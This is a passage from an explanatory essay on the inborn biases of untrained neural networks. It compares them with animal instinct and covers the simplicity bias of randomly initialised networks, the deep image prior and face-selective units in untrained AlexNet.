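# Inborn biases of untrained neural networks, and what pretraining and preference tuning add to them

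## What instinct, inductive bias and pretraining mean

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers in it, its weights. Engineers give those numbers random values at the start and then adjust them on data until the outputs become useful. Before the adjustment begins the network has seen nothing, and it is natural to think of it as a blank slate. That is not quite right, because random weights do not give a random function. When Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, filled small networks with random weights, some kinds of function came out nearly every time and others hardly ever. (With the commonest designs, the result is nearly always a simple function.)

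Locke thought of the mind as white paper that experience writes on, while Leibniz compared it to a block of marble whose veins make some statues easier to carve than others. *What is there in the neural network before learning happens?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the marble comparison to untrained networks, and it seems to fit them better than white paper does. But an instinct is much more specific than a vein in marble. For example, a chick that hatches in the dark will run towards some moving shapes rather than others the first time it sees anything. It is an open question whether untrained networks have anything like that, and what later training adds to it or takes away.

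### From random numbers to a tuned model

The plainest kind of network is the multilayer perceptron. It is a stack of layers, and each layer takes in a list of numbers x and computes

φ(Wx + b)

where W is a table of weights, b is a list of further adjustable numbers, and φ is a fixed function, the activation, that bends the result. The ReLU activation turns every negative number into zero and leaves the rest alone. TanH squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. Without some such bend the whole stack would collapse into a single linear formula. The architecture is everything about this arrangement that stays the same whatever the weights are: how many layers there are, how they connect, which activation they use. Most current language models have a more elaborate architecture, the transformer, in which the calculation at each point in a text can draw on what came before.

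A random-number generator supplies the starting weights. The seed is the number that sets the generator going, so the same architecture with the same seed gives the same network every time, and a new seed gives a new one. The draw has limits. Teney and colleagues took each weight, with equal probability, from anywhere between −s and s, where

s = √(6 / (n_in + n_out))

and the two n's count the numbers that go into a layer and come out of it, so that larger layers get smaller weights. An untrained network is one that still has its random starting weights. Anyone who draws the weights again and again, and notes each time which function results, is estimating the network's prior over functions: the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes a given function.

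Training needs a loss, a number that grows with the network's error. For each weight w, calculus gives the slope of the loss L, which is how fast the loss would change if that weight went up slightly. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step downhill,

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

with η as the step size, and repeats this over many batches of examples.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which gradient descent raises the probability the model assigns to the actual next token at each point in a large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but has not yet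 been trained to be helpful or polite.

Fine-tuning continues training the base model on a narrower set of data or rewards. Preference tuning is fine-tuning based on judgements in which people, or sometimes another model, pick the better of two outputs. Some methods train the model directly on these choices. Others first train a second network, the reward model, to predict which output people would prefer, and use its score as a reward. The network being tuned is then called the policy, a rule that gives a probability to each action or token. The policy produces an output, the reward model scores it, and the update makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Developers often add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model, usually the model before tuning.

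A reward of this kind can act only on outputs that the policy produces. A base model already writes sentences of varying quality, which a judge can compare, but an untrained language model produces meaningless strings of tokens that a judge has little basis for ranking. A model's behavioural baseline is the distribution of outputs it produces when preference tuning begins, and this baseline is far richer in a pretrained model.

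### Where a trained model's behaviour comes from

Training examples do not determine how a learner should generalize to new inputs. Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, gives the example of a network trained to return four-digit binary numbers unchanged, so that 0010 gives 0010 and 1000 gives 1000. All the training numbers are even, so the last digit is always 0. When shown 1111, people answer 1111, but a multilayer perceptron typically answers 1110. Both answers are consistent with the examples. They differ because of inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, concludes from the No Free Lunch theorem, a result in learning theory, that a learner must make assumptions about its data to learn from them.

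In Marcus's example, the architecture is largely responsible for the result. Each output digit of a perceptron has its own weights, so what the network learns about the first three digits does not carry over to the last. It would carry over if the architecture applied the same weights to every digit.

Starting weights account for differences between networks with the same architecture. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) compares image networks by their local geometry, meaning which inputs lie close together in a network's internal representation. Two untrained copies of one architecture with different random seeds had an average overlap of 0.83, while networks from different architecture families had an overlap of about 0.54. On this measure, architecture makes a larger difference than the seed.

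Researchers disagree about how much the training procedure contributes. One test is to draw random weights repeatedly, without gradient descent, and keep only the networks that fit the training data. If these networks do as well on new data as ordinarily trained ones, that performance does not depend on gradient descent. *Deep lifts* (2026), in a review of this work, credits Mingard and colleagues with evidence that the architecture's prior over functions captures a significant part of the bias found after ordinary training. It also cites Alexander and colleagues for a contrasting case in matrix factorisation, where the task is to rebuild a table of numbers as a product of other tables. Gradient methods can do better than random sampling on this task, and that advantage must come from the training procedure.

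The last source is the training data. Marcus gave GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the words "Two soldiers walked into a bar", and it continued with the soldiers spending all their money on drinks. The connection between bars, money and drinks came from the text it was trained on, and no choice of activation or step size could have supplied it.

Chollet divides what people are born with into three classes: reflexes, such as a baby's grasp; priors about how to learn, such as the assumption that things are continuous in space and time; and priors about the world, such as the expectation that objects persist or that other creatures have goals. He admits that the boundaries are fluid, since the brain's machinery for navigating in two dimensions could belong to either of the last two. The distinction is still useful for networks, because an architecture mostly contributes a way of learning,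 while facts about the world normally come from the data. A base model therefore starts preference tuning with a large stock of something like Chollet's priors about the world, which an untrained network almost entirely lacks.

### Instinct in animals

Systematic experiments on instinct began with ethology, the biological study of behaviour. Its founders, Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, shared a Nobel Prize in 1973 with Karl von Frisch. Lorenz found that much of what birds do consists of fixed action patterns, stereotyped movements that a specific "key stimulus" sets off. He showed that birds need not learn these movements, because naive animals, such as young birds from an incubator, also performed them (Karolinska Institutet, 1973). Tinbergen used dummies to find out which features of a gull's bill make a nestling peck at it for food. Exaggerated versions of these features could draw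 a stronger response than the real ones.

In their early work the two men held that an innate behaviour is constant in form, typical of the species, and able to develop in animals raised alone with no chance to practise it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) describes these criteria and the deprivation experiment used to test for them. For example, an experimenter raises a songbird from the egg without letting it hear its own species, then observes what it sings the following spring.

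Imprinting combines inborn preferences with learning. A newly hatched duckling follows the first moving object it sees, normally its mother but sometimes a cardboard box, and forms an attachment to it. For a chick, seeing a conspicuous object for 15 minutes can be enough, according to *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting*. The chick learns which particular object to follow, but it prefers some objects beforehand. McCabe (2019), in *Visual Imprinting in Birds*, describes an inborn readiness to approach anything with the head and neck of an animal, including a stuffed hen or a stuffed polecat. Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005), in *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, found that chicks hatched in darkness also approach the motion of a walking animal, even when the animal is a cat. These preferences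 direct the chick roughly towards animals, and it then learns an attachment to one of them. Long exposure to a second object can reverse the attachment, according to McCabe's review, although the chick tends to drift back to the first. Karolinska Institutet was therefore wrong to call the result irreversible.

Biologists and philosophers have argued over the word "innate" for more than a century. The American psychologist Daniel Lehrman objected in 1953 that a deprivation experiment shows only that the thing withheld was unnecessary. A bird that sings correctly without hearing song may still have needed some other experience. Tinbergen came to agree, and by 1963 he thought the word did more harm than good. He also gave up much of his earlier theory of instinct, which Beer (2020) describes in *Niko Tinbergen and questions of instinct* as a built-in motivational system that worked rather like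 a hydraulic device. Lorenz kept the word but changed its meaning. He now called a trait innate to the extent that the information behind it came from natural selection rather than the individual's surroundings. By this definition, the calluses that ostriches hatch with where their legs will press on the ground are innate, but the calluses that rubbing produces on a labourer's hands are not.

The word "innate" refers to several properties that need not occur together. The biologist Patrick Bateson counted at least six meanings, among them present at birth, shared by the whole species, adapted by evolution, and not learned. He complained that researchers show that a behaviour has one of these properties and then assume it has another. With the philosopher Matteo Mameli, he later collected 26 candidate definitions and found eight worth keeping. Researchers still dispute whether the properties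 they describe tend to occur together. *Konrad Lorenz on Instinct and Phylogenetic Information* points out that some behaviour is stereotyped, typical of a species and apparently unlearned, whether or not Lorenz's theory is right. For such cases, "instinct" can mean a specific behaviour or readiness that an animal has without learning it, that its species shares, and that selection has shaped.

### Five questions about an inborn bias

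Since the properties come apart, it is safer to ask about them one at a time:

1. Is the bias there before any data?
2. Is it the same in every individual of the kind?
3. Is it directed at particular things or actions?
4. Did selection put it there because it was useful?
5. Does it survive later learning?

An experiment on chicks shows how the answers can differ. Versace, Ragusa and Vallortigara (2019), in *A transient time window for early predispositions in newborn chicks*, hatched three breeds in darkness and put each chick in a running wheel between two screens. One screen showed a red disc moving at constant speed, and the other showed it speeding up and slowing down, with the same average speed. On the first day, the 88 chicks that moved did on average 59 per cent of their running towards the disc that changed speed, where chance would give 50. Individual chicks varied widely, but the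 breeds did not differ overall, even after twenty years without interbreeding. So the preference precedes visual experience, has a definite target, and is common to the breeds, though not uniform among chicks. Versace and colleagues infer that selection favoured it, which is reasonable but indirect. Yet another 51 chicks, which stayed in the dark until the third day, showed no preference (49 per cent), so it had gone before they had seen anything. A bias that disappears early can evidently still be an instinct, and the fifth question should not be a condition that a network has to meet.

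It is easy to test whether a network has a bias without data, because an experimenter can run the network before training. The same test is impossible in animals, since no egg develops without an environment. The most natural counterpart to a "kind" of animal is an architecture, and the individuals are networks with different random seeds. A bias that changes from seed to seed is therefore more like a trait of the individual network than an instinct.

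Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, reserved "instinct" for definite knowledge that arises without teaching. He attributed general capacities to the organisation of the nervous system, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In Wallace's terms, a network that merely finds some patterns easier to learn than others has a general capacity rather than an instinct.

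Selection is hard to apply to networks, because they do not breed. But researchers keep the designs that learn well and drop the others, and Teney and colleagues point to this selection when they doubt that all networks generalise well by nature. It may be a fair counterpart to natural selection. On Lorenz's later view, though, it would also matter whether this selection has put any information about the world into the network, or only a better way of acquiring it.

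Training can preserve, transform or erase a network's starting bias, according to *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026). Which of these happens seems to depend on what one measures. In *To Align or Not To Align*, the overlap in local geometry between a pretrained image network and a random one averaged only 0.19, well below the figure for two untrained networks of different architectures. Teney and colleagues found that the complexity of a network's function at the start correlates strongly with its complexity after training.

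## Random networks and their preference for simple functions

An experimenter can measure the prior over functions directly, at least for small networks. The easiest networks to use compute Boolean functions, taking a few inputs that are each 0 or 1 and giving a single output of 0 or 1. For each random draw of the weights, the experimenter runs every possible input through the network and records the outputs in a fixed order. The resulting string of 0s and 1s identifies the function, and the experimenter counts how often each string comes up.

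Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, write the quantity behind these counts as

P(f) = ∫ 1[N(Θ) = f] P_par(Θ) dΘ

Θ stands for all the network's weights, P_par for the distribution they are drawn from, and N(Θ) for the function the network computes with those weights. The term 1[…] equals 1 if that function is f and 0 otherwise. P(f) is therefore the probability that weights drawn from P_par produce f. For most networks the integral is too hard to compute and P(f) has to be estimated from the counts, but for a very small network it can be solved by hand.

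### A unit with two inputs

Take a single threshold unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂. It outputs 1 if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > 0

and 0 otherwise. It has no bias term, which is a constant that many networks add to the sum. (This "bias" has nothing to do with inductive bias.)

There are four possible inputs. The sum is zero on (0,0) whatever the weights are, so the output there is always 0. The output is 1 on (1,0) if w₁ is positive, on (0,1) if w₂ is positive, and on (1,1) if w₁ + w₂ is positive.

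Suppose each weight is drawn independently from the same distribution, symmetric around zero. With probability 1/4, both weights are positive and the unit outputs 1 on three inputs. With probability 1/4, both are negative and it never outputs 1. In the remaining half of cases, the signs differ, so the unit outputs 1 on the input that uses only the positive weight and 0 on the input that uses only the negative one. On (1,1), it outputs 1 if the positive weight is larger in magnitude, which happens in half of these cases. The unit therefore outputs 1 on two inputs with probability 1/4, and on one input with probability 1/4.

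For comparison, we can choose a function at random without a network. We fix f(0,0) = 0, because the unit always outputs 0 for that input, and toss a coin for each of the other three outputs. Of the eight equally likely functions, one has no 1s among its outputs, three have one, three have two, and one has three.

| Number of inputs with output 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold unit with random weights | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
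| Function chosen at random | 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 |

The unit produces the two lopsided functions, "always 0" and "x₁ or x₂", twice as often as a random choice would. Four others, such as "copy x₁", have probability 1/8 each, the same as in the random choice. The last two, "exactly one of x₁ and x₂" and "x₁ and x₂", never occur. "And" would need two non-positive weights with a positive sum. By ordinary standards "and" is as simple as "or", so at this size the bias is towards lopsided functions, and only loosely towards simple ones.

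Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, proved that the flat row in the table holds for any number of inputs. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ possible input strings, and the number T of strings on which the unit outputs 1 satisfies

P(T = t) = 2⁻ⁿ for every t from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1

The proof splits the random draw of the weights into two steps, first their sizes and then their signs. In the two-input case, with the larger weight written first, the sign patterns ++, +−, −+ and −− give counts of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Mingard and colleagues showed that for any number of inputs n, each of the 2ⁿ sign patterns gives a different count, whatever the sizes are (apart from exact ties, which have probability zero). The sign patterns are equally likely, so the counts are too. The result holds whether the weights come from a bell curve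 or a flat distribution, as long as flipping a weight's sign leaves the probability unchanged.

Every count has the same probability, but that probability is divided among very different numbers of functions. With seven inputs, "always 0" is the only function with a count of zero, so it gets the full 1/128. Seven functions output 1 on a single string, so they average 1/896 each. Counts in the middle of the range include far more functions, each with a tiny probability. A uniformly random choice among all functions that output 0 on the all-zero string would give "always 0" a probability of about 6 × 10⁻³⁹.

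In the title, "low entropy" means that a function is lopsided, giving one output much more often than the other. Very lopsided functions have short formulas, because any Boolean function can be written out by listing the strings on which it gives the rarer output. For a function of n inputs that outputs 1 on t strings, this takes at most n × min(t, 2ⁿ − t) − 1 uses of "and" and "or". A simple function need not be lopsided, though. "Copy the last input" is very simple and outputs 1 on exactly half the strings. Untrained networks also favor simple functions of this kind. Among seven-input functions that output 1 on 64 of the 128 strings, Mingard and colleagues found that the seven most probable were the ones that copy a single input.

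They also found an exception when the inputs are −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. Every string then has an opposite on which the unit gives the opposite answer, so exactly half the outputs are 1 and no lopsided function can occur. Adding ReLU layers quickly brought the lopsidedness back. For very wide networks without bias terms, Mingard and colleagues proved that an extra ReLU layer never raises the average entropy and normally lowers it. In extremely deep networks, nearly all the probability goes to "always 0" and "always 1", which are the simplest possible functions but not useful ones.

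### Ten billion random networks

A single unit can compute only a small fraction of the Boolean functions. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, used a network that can compute almost all of them. It had seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one output. There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, Boolean functions of seven inputs, and if they were equally likely nobody would ever draw the same one twice. Yet in samples of up to ten billion networks some functions came up again and again. When the team ranked the functions by frequency, the probability of the one at rank r was close to

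P(r) = 1 / (r × ln 2¹²⁸)

which gives about 1.1 per cent for the commonest function and a tenth of that for the tenth. Followed down to the last rank, the formula implies that probabilities range over 39 orders of magnitude. This is an extrapolation, since ten billion draws can reveal only the top ten orders or so. Changing the distribution of the weights made very little difference.

The frequent functions were simple ones. The ideal measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, but no procedure can compute it in general. Valle Pérez and colleagues used Lempel–Ziv complexity as a stand-in. A compression algorithm reads the 128 outputs from left to right and keeps a dictionary of the pieces it has not met before, so that a repetitive string like 010101… needs few entries. The probabilities stayed under a ceiling of the form

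P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is the complexity and a and b depend on the network. Each fixed step up in complexity halves the ceiling. The formula comes from algorithmic information theory and has a gap in it, because it does not establish that a network is biased at all, only that any strong bias must be towards simplicity. The theorem about threshold units fills that gap for one very small network.

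A simple prior is useful only if it helps on new data. Valle Pérez and colleagues made the connection with a result from learning theory. Let P(U) be the probability that a network with random weights happens to label all m training examples correctly. Imagine a learner that picks among the fitting functions in proportion to their prior probability. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of examples, its expected error ε on new data obeys

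−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

So the more likely it is to match the training labels by chance, the lower the guaranteed maximum error. The team approximated P(U) for networks with 10,000 training images sorted into two classes. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a fully connected network had an error of 3.1 per cent, and the bound was 16.9 per cent. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the error was 34.1 per cent and the bound was 51.8 per cent, which doesn't guarantee better results than guessing. The bounds do rise and fall with the actual errors, including when the team deliberately scrambled some of the labels.

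### Weakening the bias

These results don't establish whether the simplicity bias is what makes the networks generalise. The ReLU networks all had a similar degree of bias, so some other property could have been responsible. In the 2023 paper, Mingard and colleagues therefore used TanH networks, in which the bias depends on the scale of the random weights. They drew the weights from a bell curve and raised its standard deviation from 1 to 8. At 1, the prior was much like a ReLU network's, and at higher values the preference for simple functions weakened.

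They then trained ten-layer networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until the networks got all 64 right, and tested them on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starts for each of three target functions. On simple targets, the networks with small weights did much better than those with large weights. The networks with small weights typically learned a function somewhat simpler than the target, while those with large weights typically learned one that was too complicated. On very complex targets, both did badly. As a control, they picked functions at random from all those that fit the training data, and these did no better than chance.

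The large-weight networks failed even though they still had a strong simplicity bias. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function. But the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so most random draws are complex unless the probability of each function, P(f), falls just as fast. In the small-weight networks, P(f) falls roughly as 2^(−K), which offsets the growth in the number of functions, so a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. In the large-weight networks, P(f) falls too slowly, and nearly every random draw is complex.

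A sceptic could answer that the scale of the starting weights also changes how gradient descent behaves, and that this did the damage. The paper has some evidence against that. By Bayes' rule, once a network has fitted the training data S, the probability of a function that fits is

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

and functions that do not fit drop out. Mingard and colleagues used an approximation of this rule to predict how complex the learned functions would be, from the prior and the data alone. The predictions matched the trained networks well at both weight scales and for several sizes of training set. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, larger starting weights and more layers also made TanH networks generalise worse, but these systems are too big for the same calculation, so the evidence there is only that the pattern looks similar.

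### The components responsible

The networks discussed so far were mostly of one or two types. In a 2024 paper, Teney and colleagues compared many more types, using continuous functions instead of Boolean ones. They gave each random network the coordinates of 64 × 64 points in a square and recorded its output at each point. Together, the outputs form a greyscale picture of the function, which is smooth for some networks and more like static for others.

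They measured the complexity of the pictures in three ways. One breaks the function down into waves and takes the average frequency, with each wave counted according to its strength:

C(f) = Σ |f̃(k)| · ‖k‖ / Σ |f̃(k)|

Here k is the frequency of a wave and f̃(k) its coefficient. A smooth function consists mostly of slow waves and scores low. The second measure does the same with polynomials in place of waves, so that a nearly straight function scores low. The third is Lempel–Ziv compression of the output values. The three agreed closely, and they gave a fairly clear list of what matters:

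| Lowers complexity | No effect | Raises complexity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and similar activations | Width of the layers | TanH, Gaussian and sine activations |
| Small weights | Size of the bias terms | Large weights |
| Layer normalisation | | Depth |
| Residual connections | | Multiplying internal signals together |

Layer normalisation rescales the numbers inside a layer to a standard average and spread. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, so part of the signal bypasses the layer's activation function. Transformers normally use both, and Teney and colleagues found that untrained transformers also tend to produce simple, repetitive output.

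ReLU is an exception, since neither depth nor large weights made its functions more complex. Part of the reason is that doubling the input to a ReLU doubles its output, so larger weights mostly stretch the function without changing its shape. A TanH unit with large weights instead jumps from −1 to 1.

Among the ReLU networks, the variation in complexity from one random draw to the next was close to zero. The bias is therefore more uniform than the chicks' preference for a disc that changes speed, which varied widely between individuals. But it doesn't favor any particular function, since different seeds give different simple functions that share only their level of complexity.

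Teney and colleagues also built a network without the bias. It adds up sine waves of fixed frequencies, and training adjusts only the strength and position of each wave. With random weights, no frequency has an advantage, and the picture it produces looks like white noise. Gradient descent works on this network as well as on any other, but the team calls the network practically useless. When trained on 40 per cent of a photograph's pixels, it reproduced those pixels perfectly, but its predictions for the rest looked random.

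A preference for simplicity therefore comes from certain components, and on some tasks networks do better without it. Teney and colleagues had networks add several whole numbers, take the remainder after division by M, and report whether it falls in the lower half of the range. The smaller M is, the more often the right answer flips as the sum increases. A ReLU network solved the task with M = 10, but with M = 7 and M = 4 it learned the training examples perfectly and failed on new ones. Some networks with other activations solved all three versions after the team tuned a multiplier that shifted their preference toward more complex functions.

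### Architecture or gradient descent

Many researchers have attributed good generalisation to gradient descent itself. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites a 2019 finding that networks trained this way learn functions of increasing complexity, starting with a nearly linear one. If training stops once the network fits the data, the function it has learned will often be fairly simple.

Gradient descent also has trouble with some functions that are easy to describe. One example is the parity of k inputs, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Knowing all but one of the inputs gives no information about the answer, so gradient descent has no partly correct solution to improve on. *Sometimes less is more* reports a formal result by Shoshani and Shamir that the difficulty grows exponentially with k for ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

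On the other side, Teney and colleagues point to work by Chiang and colleagues, who searched without gradients for weights that fitted the training data. The networks they found did well on new data about as often as ordinarily trained ones. Teney and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that the result held with a different loss function but disappeared when they replaced the network with the one made of sine waves. This seems to be the best evidence that good generalisation comes from the architecture, because the search stayed the same and only the prior changed.

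They also started with a ReLU network that already computed a complex function and trained it on simple data using gradient descent, which produced a simple solution. This is evidence against the idea that the exact starting weights determine the result, but the experiment cannot separate the influence of gradient descent from that of the architecture. In a second, more helpful test, the team trained a ReLU network on a detailed picture and then shuffled the weights within each layer. The network went back to computing a simple function. The detail had depended on the exact arrangement of the weights, while the architecture's bias towards simplicity remained. TanH networks kept some of their complexity after shuffling, because part of it depended on the size of the weights.

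The most direct approach is to compare the functions that training finds with those that random sampling finds. Valle Pérez and colleagues did this for their seven-input network, using a mathematical approximation for the random sampling. The two methods' probabilities agreed closely, with some scatter. They used two variants of gradient descent because the plain version never fitted the data completely. Mingard and colleagues cite their group's later comparison, on many data sets and architectures, which found agreement "to first order".

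These findings do not rule out a contribution from gradient descent. Teney and colleagues say explicitly that their results do not invalidate the work on its biases, and Mingard and colleagues allow that it may have useful biases of its own. In matrix factorisation, for example, gradient methods can beat random sampling. The theoretical results for random sampling also have limits. *Deep lifts* states that one of the main results, by Buzaglo and colleagues, covers only data without label errors.

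Mingard and colleagues distinguish the question of why networks with far more weights than training examples generalise at all from the question of why one such network does a few per cent better than another. The evidence for the role of architecture mostly bears on the first question. The details of training can matter a good deal for the second.

One version of the case for architecture is that solutions which generalise well take up more of the space of possible weights, so any search is likely to land on one. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) objects that this is either a tautology or ill-defined, since whether a solution generalises well depends on the data used to test it. A bias towards simple functions avoids this problem because it depends only on how the learner is set up.

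### Where simplicity gets in the way

Even a well-defined simplicity bias explains good generalisation only if the simple solution is usually the right one. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that explanations of this kind tend to presuppose that it is. This assumption cannot hold for every possible task because, as Mingard and colleagues note, a learner with a simplicity bias does no better than one that picks at random when averaged over all target functions. The bias helps because the tasks people care about tend to have some structure, though how much varies.

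Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, looked for real tasks where the bias does harm. They learned the activation function from data, representing it as about 50 adjustable points joined by straight lines, which can take almost any shape. An inner loop trained a network from fresh random weights with the activation held fixed. An outer loop then adjusted the activation to lower the error on examples the inner loop had not used. After many rounds, this gives an activation that suits the task and can be reused in other networks.

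In a table of data, a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the right answer abruptly, and a smooth function will miss this. On 16 such data sets, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, an older method that divides the data by yes-or-no questions. Networks with learned activations matched the trees. Learned activations also helped when a network had to give the class of an image as a number instead of choosing from a list, and on that task the more accurate networks computed more complex functions.

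The simplicity bias can also make a network learn the wrong thing. Teney and colleagues trained networks on collages of a handwritten digit and a photograph, either of which was enough to determine the label. The ReLU network relied entirely on the digit. When only the photograph was informative, its accuracy was no better than the 10 per cent expected from guessing. An activation function learned for the purpose shifted the network towards the photograph, but with enough training the network went back to relying mainly on the simpler features.

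In "grokking", a network fits its training data early but starts to generalise only much later. This typically happens on arithmetic puzzles such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder. On one such puzzle, the learned activation function looked like a sine wave, and training converged about ten times faster than with ReLU. A single activation function learned on 22 of these puzzles together reached an average accuracy of 61.5 per cent, compared with 19.9 per cent for ReLU. The paper tested only small multilayer perceptrons, so it is unclear how much a large modern model would gain from learned activation functions.

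*Sometimes less is more* cites a 2026 study of how transformers learn Boolean functions, including parity. The transformers' simplicity bias was so extreme that it was possible to construct noisy data sets from which they failed to learn.

Image classification was the exception in the 2025 experiments, since learned activations hardly improved on ReLU there. When the search started from ReLU, it ended very close to GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU already in wide use. When it started from a flat line, it found a wave-like shape that worked about as well. Teney and colleagues suggest that researchers arrived at ReLU and GELU by trial and error, largely on image tasks, which would explain why the inborn bias of standard networks fits photographs better than tables or remainders.

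## Image networks that work before training

Most of the networks in the last section were multilayer perceptrons, where each unit takes in every number from the layer below. Image networks usually use convolution instead, a pattern of connections that builds in much more specific assumptions about the data than the choice of activation does.

A convolutional layer has a small table of weights, the filter, often three pixels by three. It computes the same weighted sum at every position in the picture:

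y(i, j) = φ( Σ w(a, b) · x(i + a, j + b) )

Here x is the picture, (i, j) is a position in it, and the sum runs over the nine offsets (a, b) from (−1, −1) to (1, 1). The result y is a new picture, called a channel. A layer usually has many filters, each producing its own channel, and each filter in the next layer takes all of these channels as input.

The output at each position depends only on the pixels around it, so the layer has a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. Because w is the same everywhere, moving an object across the picture moves the response with it. A fully connected layer has neither property. To turn one 64 × 64 picture into another, it needs a separate weight for every pair of input and output pixels, nearly 17 million, whereas a single filter has nine. Its structure also doesn't distinguish neighbouring pixels from distant ones. If the pixels of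 every photograph were scrambled in the same way, a fully connected network would learn just as well, but a convolutional network would lose its advantage.

Without that advantage, as *Deep social neuroscience* explains, a network might need examples of cats of every shape in every part of the picture. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* describes local connections, shared weights and the hierarchy of layers as hard-coded knowledge of how natural images are laid out. This partly meets Lorenz's later definition of "innate", which depends on where the information in a trait came from. Engineers took the idea from biological vision and kept it because it worked on photographs, so the design contains some information about the world.

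### Restoring one photograph

Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, measured what a convolutional architecture contributes by taking away the training set. They used a generator, a network that outputs a picture, with about two million weights. The procedure is short:

1. Give the network random weights θ.
2. Feed it a block of random noise z, which stays the same throughout.
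3. Use gradient descent to make the output f_θ(z) match one damaged photograph x₀, by minimising ‖f_θ(z) − x₀‖².
4. Stop after a set number of steps and keep the output.

This works because the network reproduces the natural structure of the photograph before it reproduces the damage. The target in step 3 is the damaged photograph, and the network never receives a clean one, so with enough steps it would reproduce the damage exactly. Ulyanov and colleagues fitted the network to a photograph, the same photograph with added noise, the photograph with its pixels shuffled, and pure noise. The error fell quickly for the first two and much more slowly for the other two. When the target was a photograph with heavy JPEG compression, the blocky artefacts had mostly gone from the output after 2,400 steps but were back by 50,000.

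Gradient descent fits the network's weights to a single image. The survey *Deep Learning for Image Super-resolution* (2019) describes the network as never trained, which is right only in the sense that it learns nothing from other images.

The same method can enlarge a picture. The program shrinks the network's output and compares it with the small original, so that the network has to supply the missing detail. The usual score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels (dB), where 3 dB more means about half the mean squared error. On two standard sets of test images, enlarged four times, the results were:

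| Method | Learns from other images | Set5 | Set14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicubic interpolation | No | 28.43 | 26.05 |
| Deep image prior | No | 29.90 | 27.00 |
| SRResNet | Yes | 32.10 | 28.53 |

Ulyanov and colleagues judge that their method visually closes most of the gap between bicubic interpolation and trained networks, but measured in decibels it closes about 40 per cent. For noise removal, they compared it only with other methods that need no training. On nine colour images it scored 29.22 dB, or 31.00 dB after they averaged the output over many steps and two runs. CBM3D, a hand-designed method, scored 31.42 dB.

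Ulyanov and colleagues also restored pictures with half the pixels missing, and beat an older technique on all eleven test images. Their method fills larger holes with texture from the rest of the picture. They do not expect it to fill in a missing face, because the network contains no information about what faces look like.

There are several accounts of why the network fits natural structure first. Chakrabarty and Maji (2019), in *The Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior*, found that it fits slow variations across the picture before fast ones, so stopping early leaves out fine detail, which contains much of the noise. Ulyanov and colleagues emphasise the shared filters, which make patches in different parts of the output resemble each other. However, learned filters wider than one pixel are apparently not essential, since the deep decoder, a simpler generator described in *Denoising and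 Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators* (2019), works as an image prior without them.

Early stopping makes it hard to separate the architecture's contribution from that of gradient descent, a problem that also arose with random networks and simple functions. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Deep Image Prior* (Cheng, Gadelha and colleagues, 2019) showed that as the number of channels grows, the random network's output approaches a Gaussian process, a random picture fully described by how strongly its pixels vary together. This process is stationary, meaning that the relation between two pixels depends only on the offset between them. Cheng and colleagues then sampled networks in proportion to this prior and their fit to the damaged picture. This removed the need to stop early and gave better restorations, which suggests that much of the effect comes from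 the prior itself.

### Units that respond to faces

A prior about how pixels vary together is still far from a chick's readiness to approach a head and neck. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) looked for something closer to the chick's bias. They gave AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers, random weights and left it untrained. Then they showed it 200 grey pictures from each of six classes: faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces. The pictures came from a set designed to keep brightness, contrast, size and position similar across classes.

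A "unit" is one filter at one position, and the last convolutional layer has 43,264 of them. Baek and colleagues called a unit face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to every other class (P < 0.001). Across 100 random networks, they found an average of 250 such units, or about 0.6 per cent of the layer. Chance alone would produce at most about 43, so the units must have been responding to some difference between the face pictures and the others.

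To measure how selective a unit was, they divided the difference between its average responses by the typical spread:

FSI = (R_face − R_nonface) / √((σ²_face + σ²_nonface) / 2)

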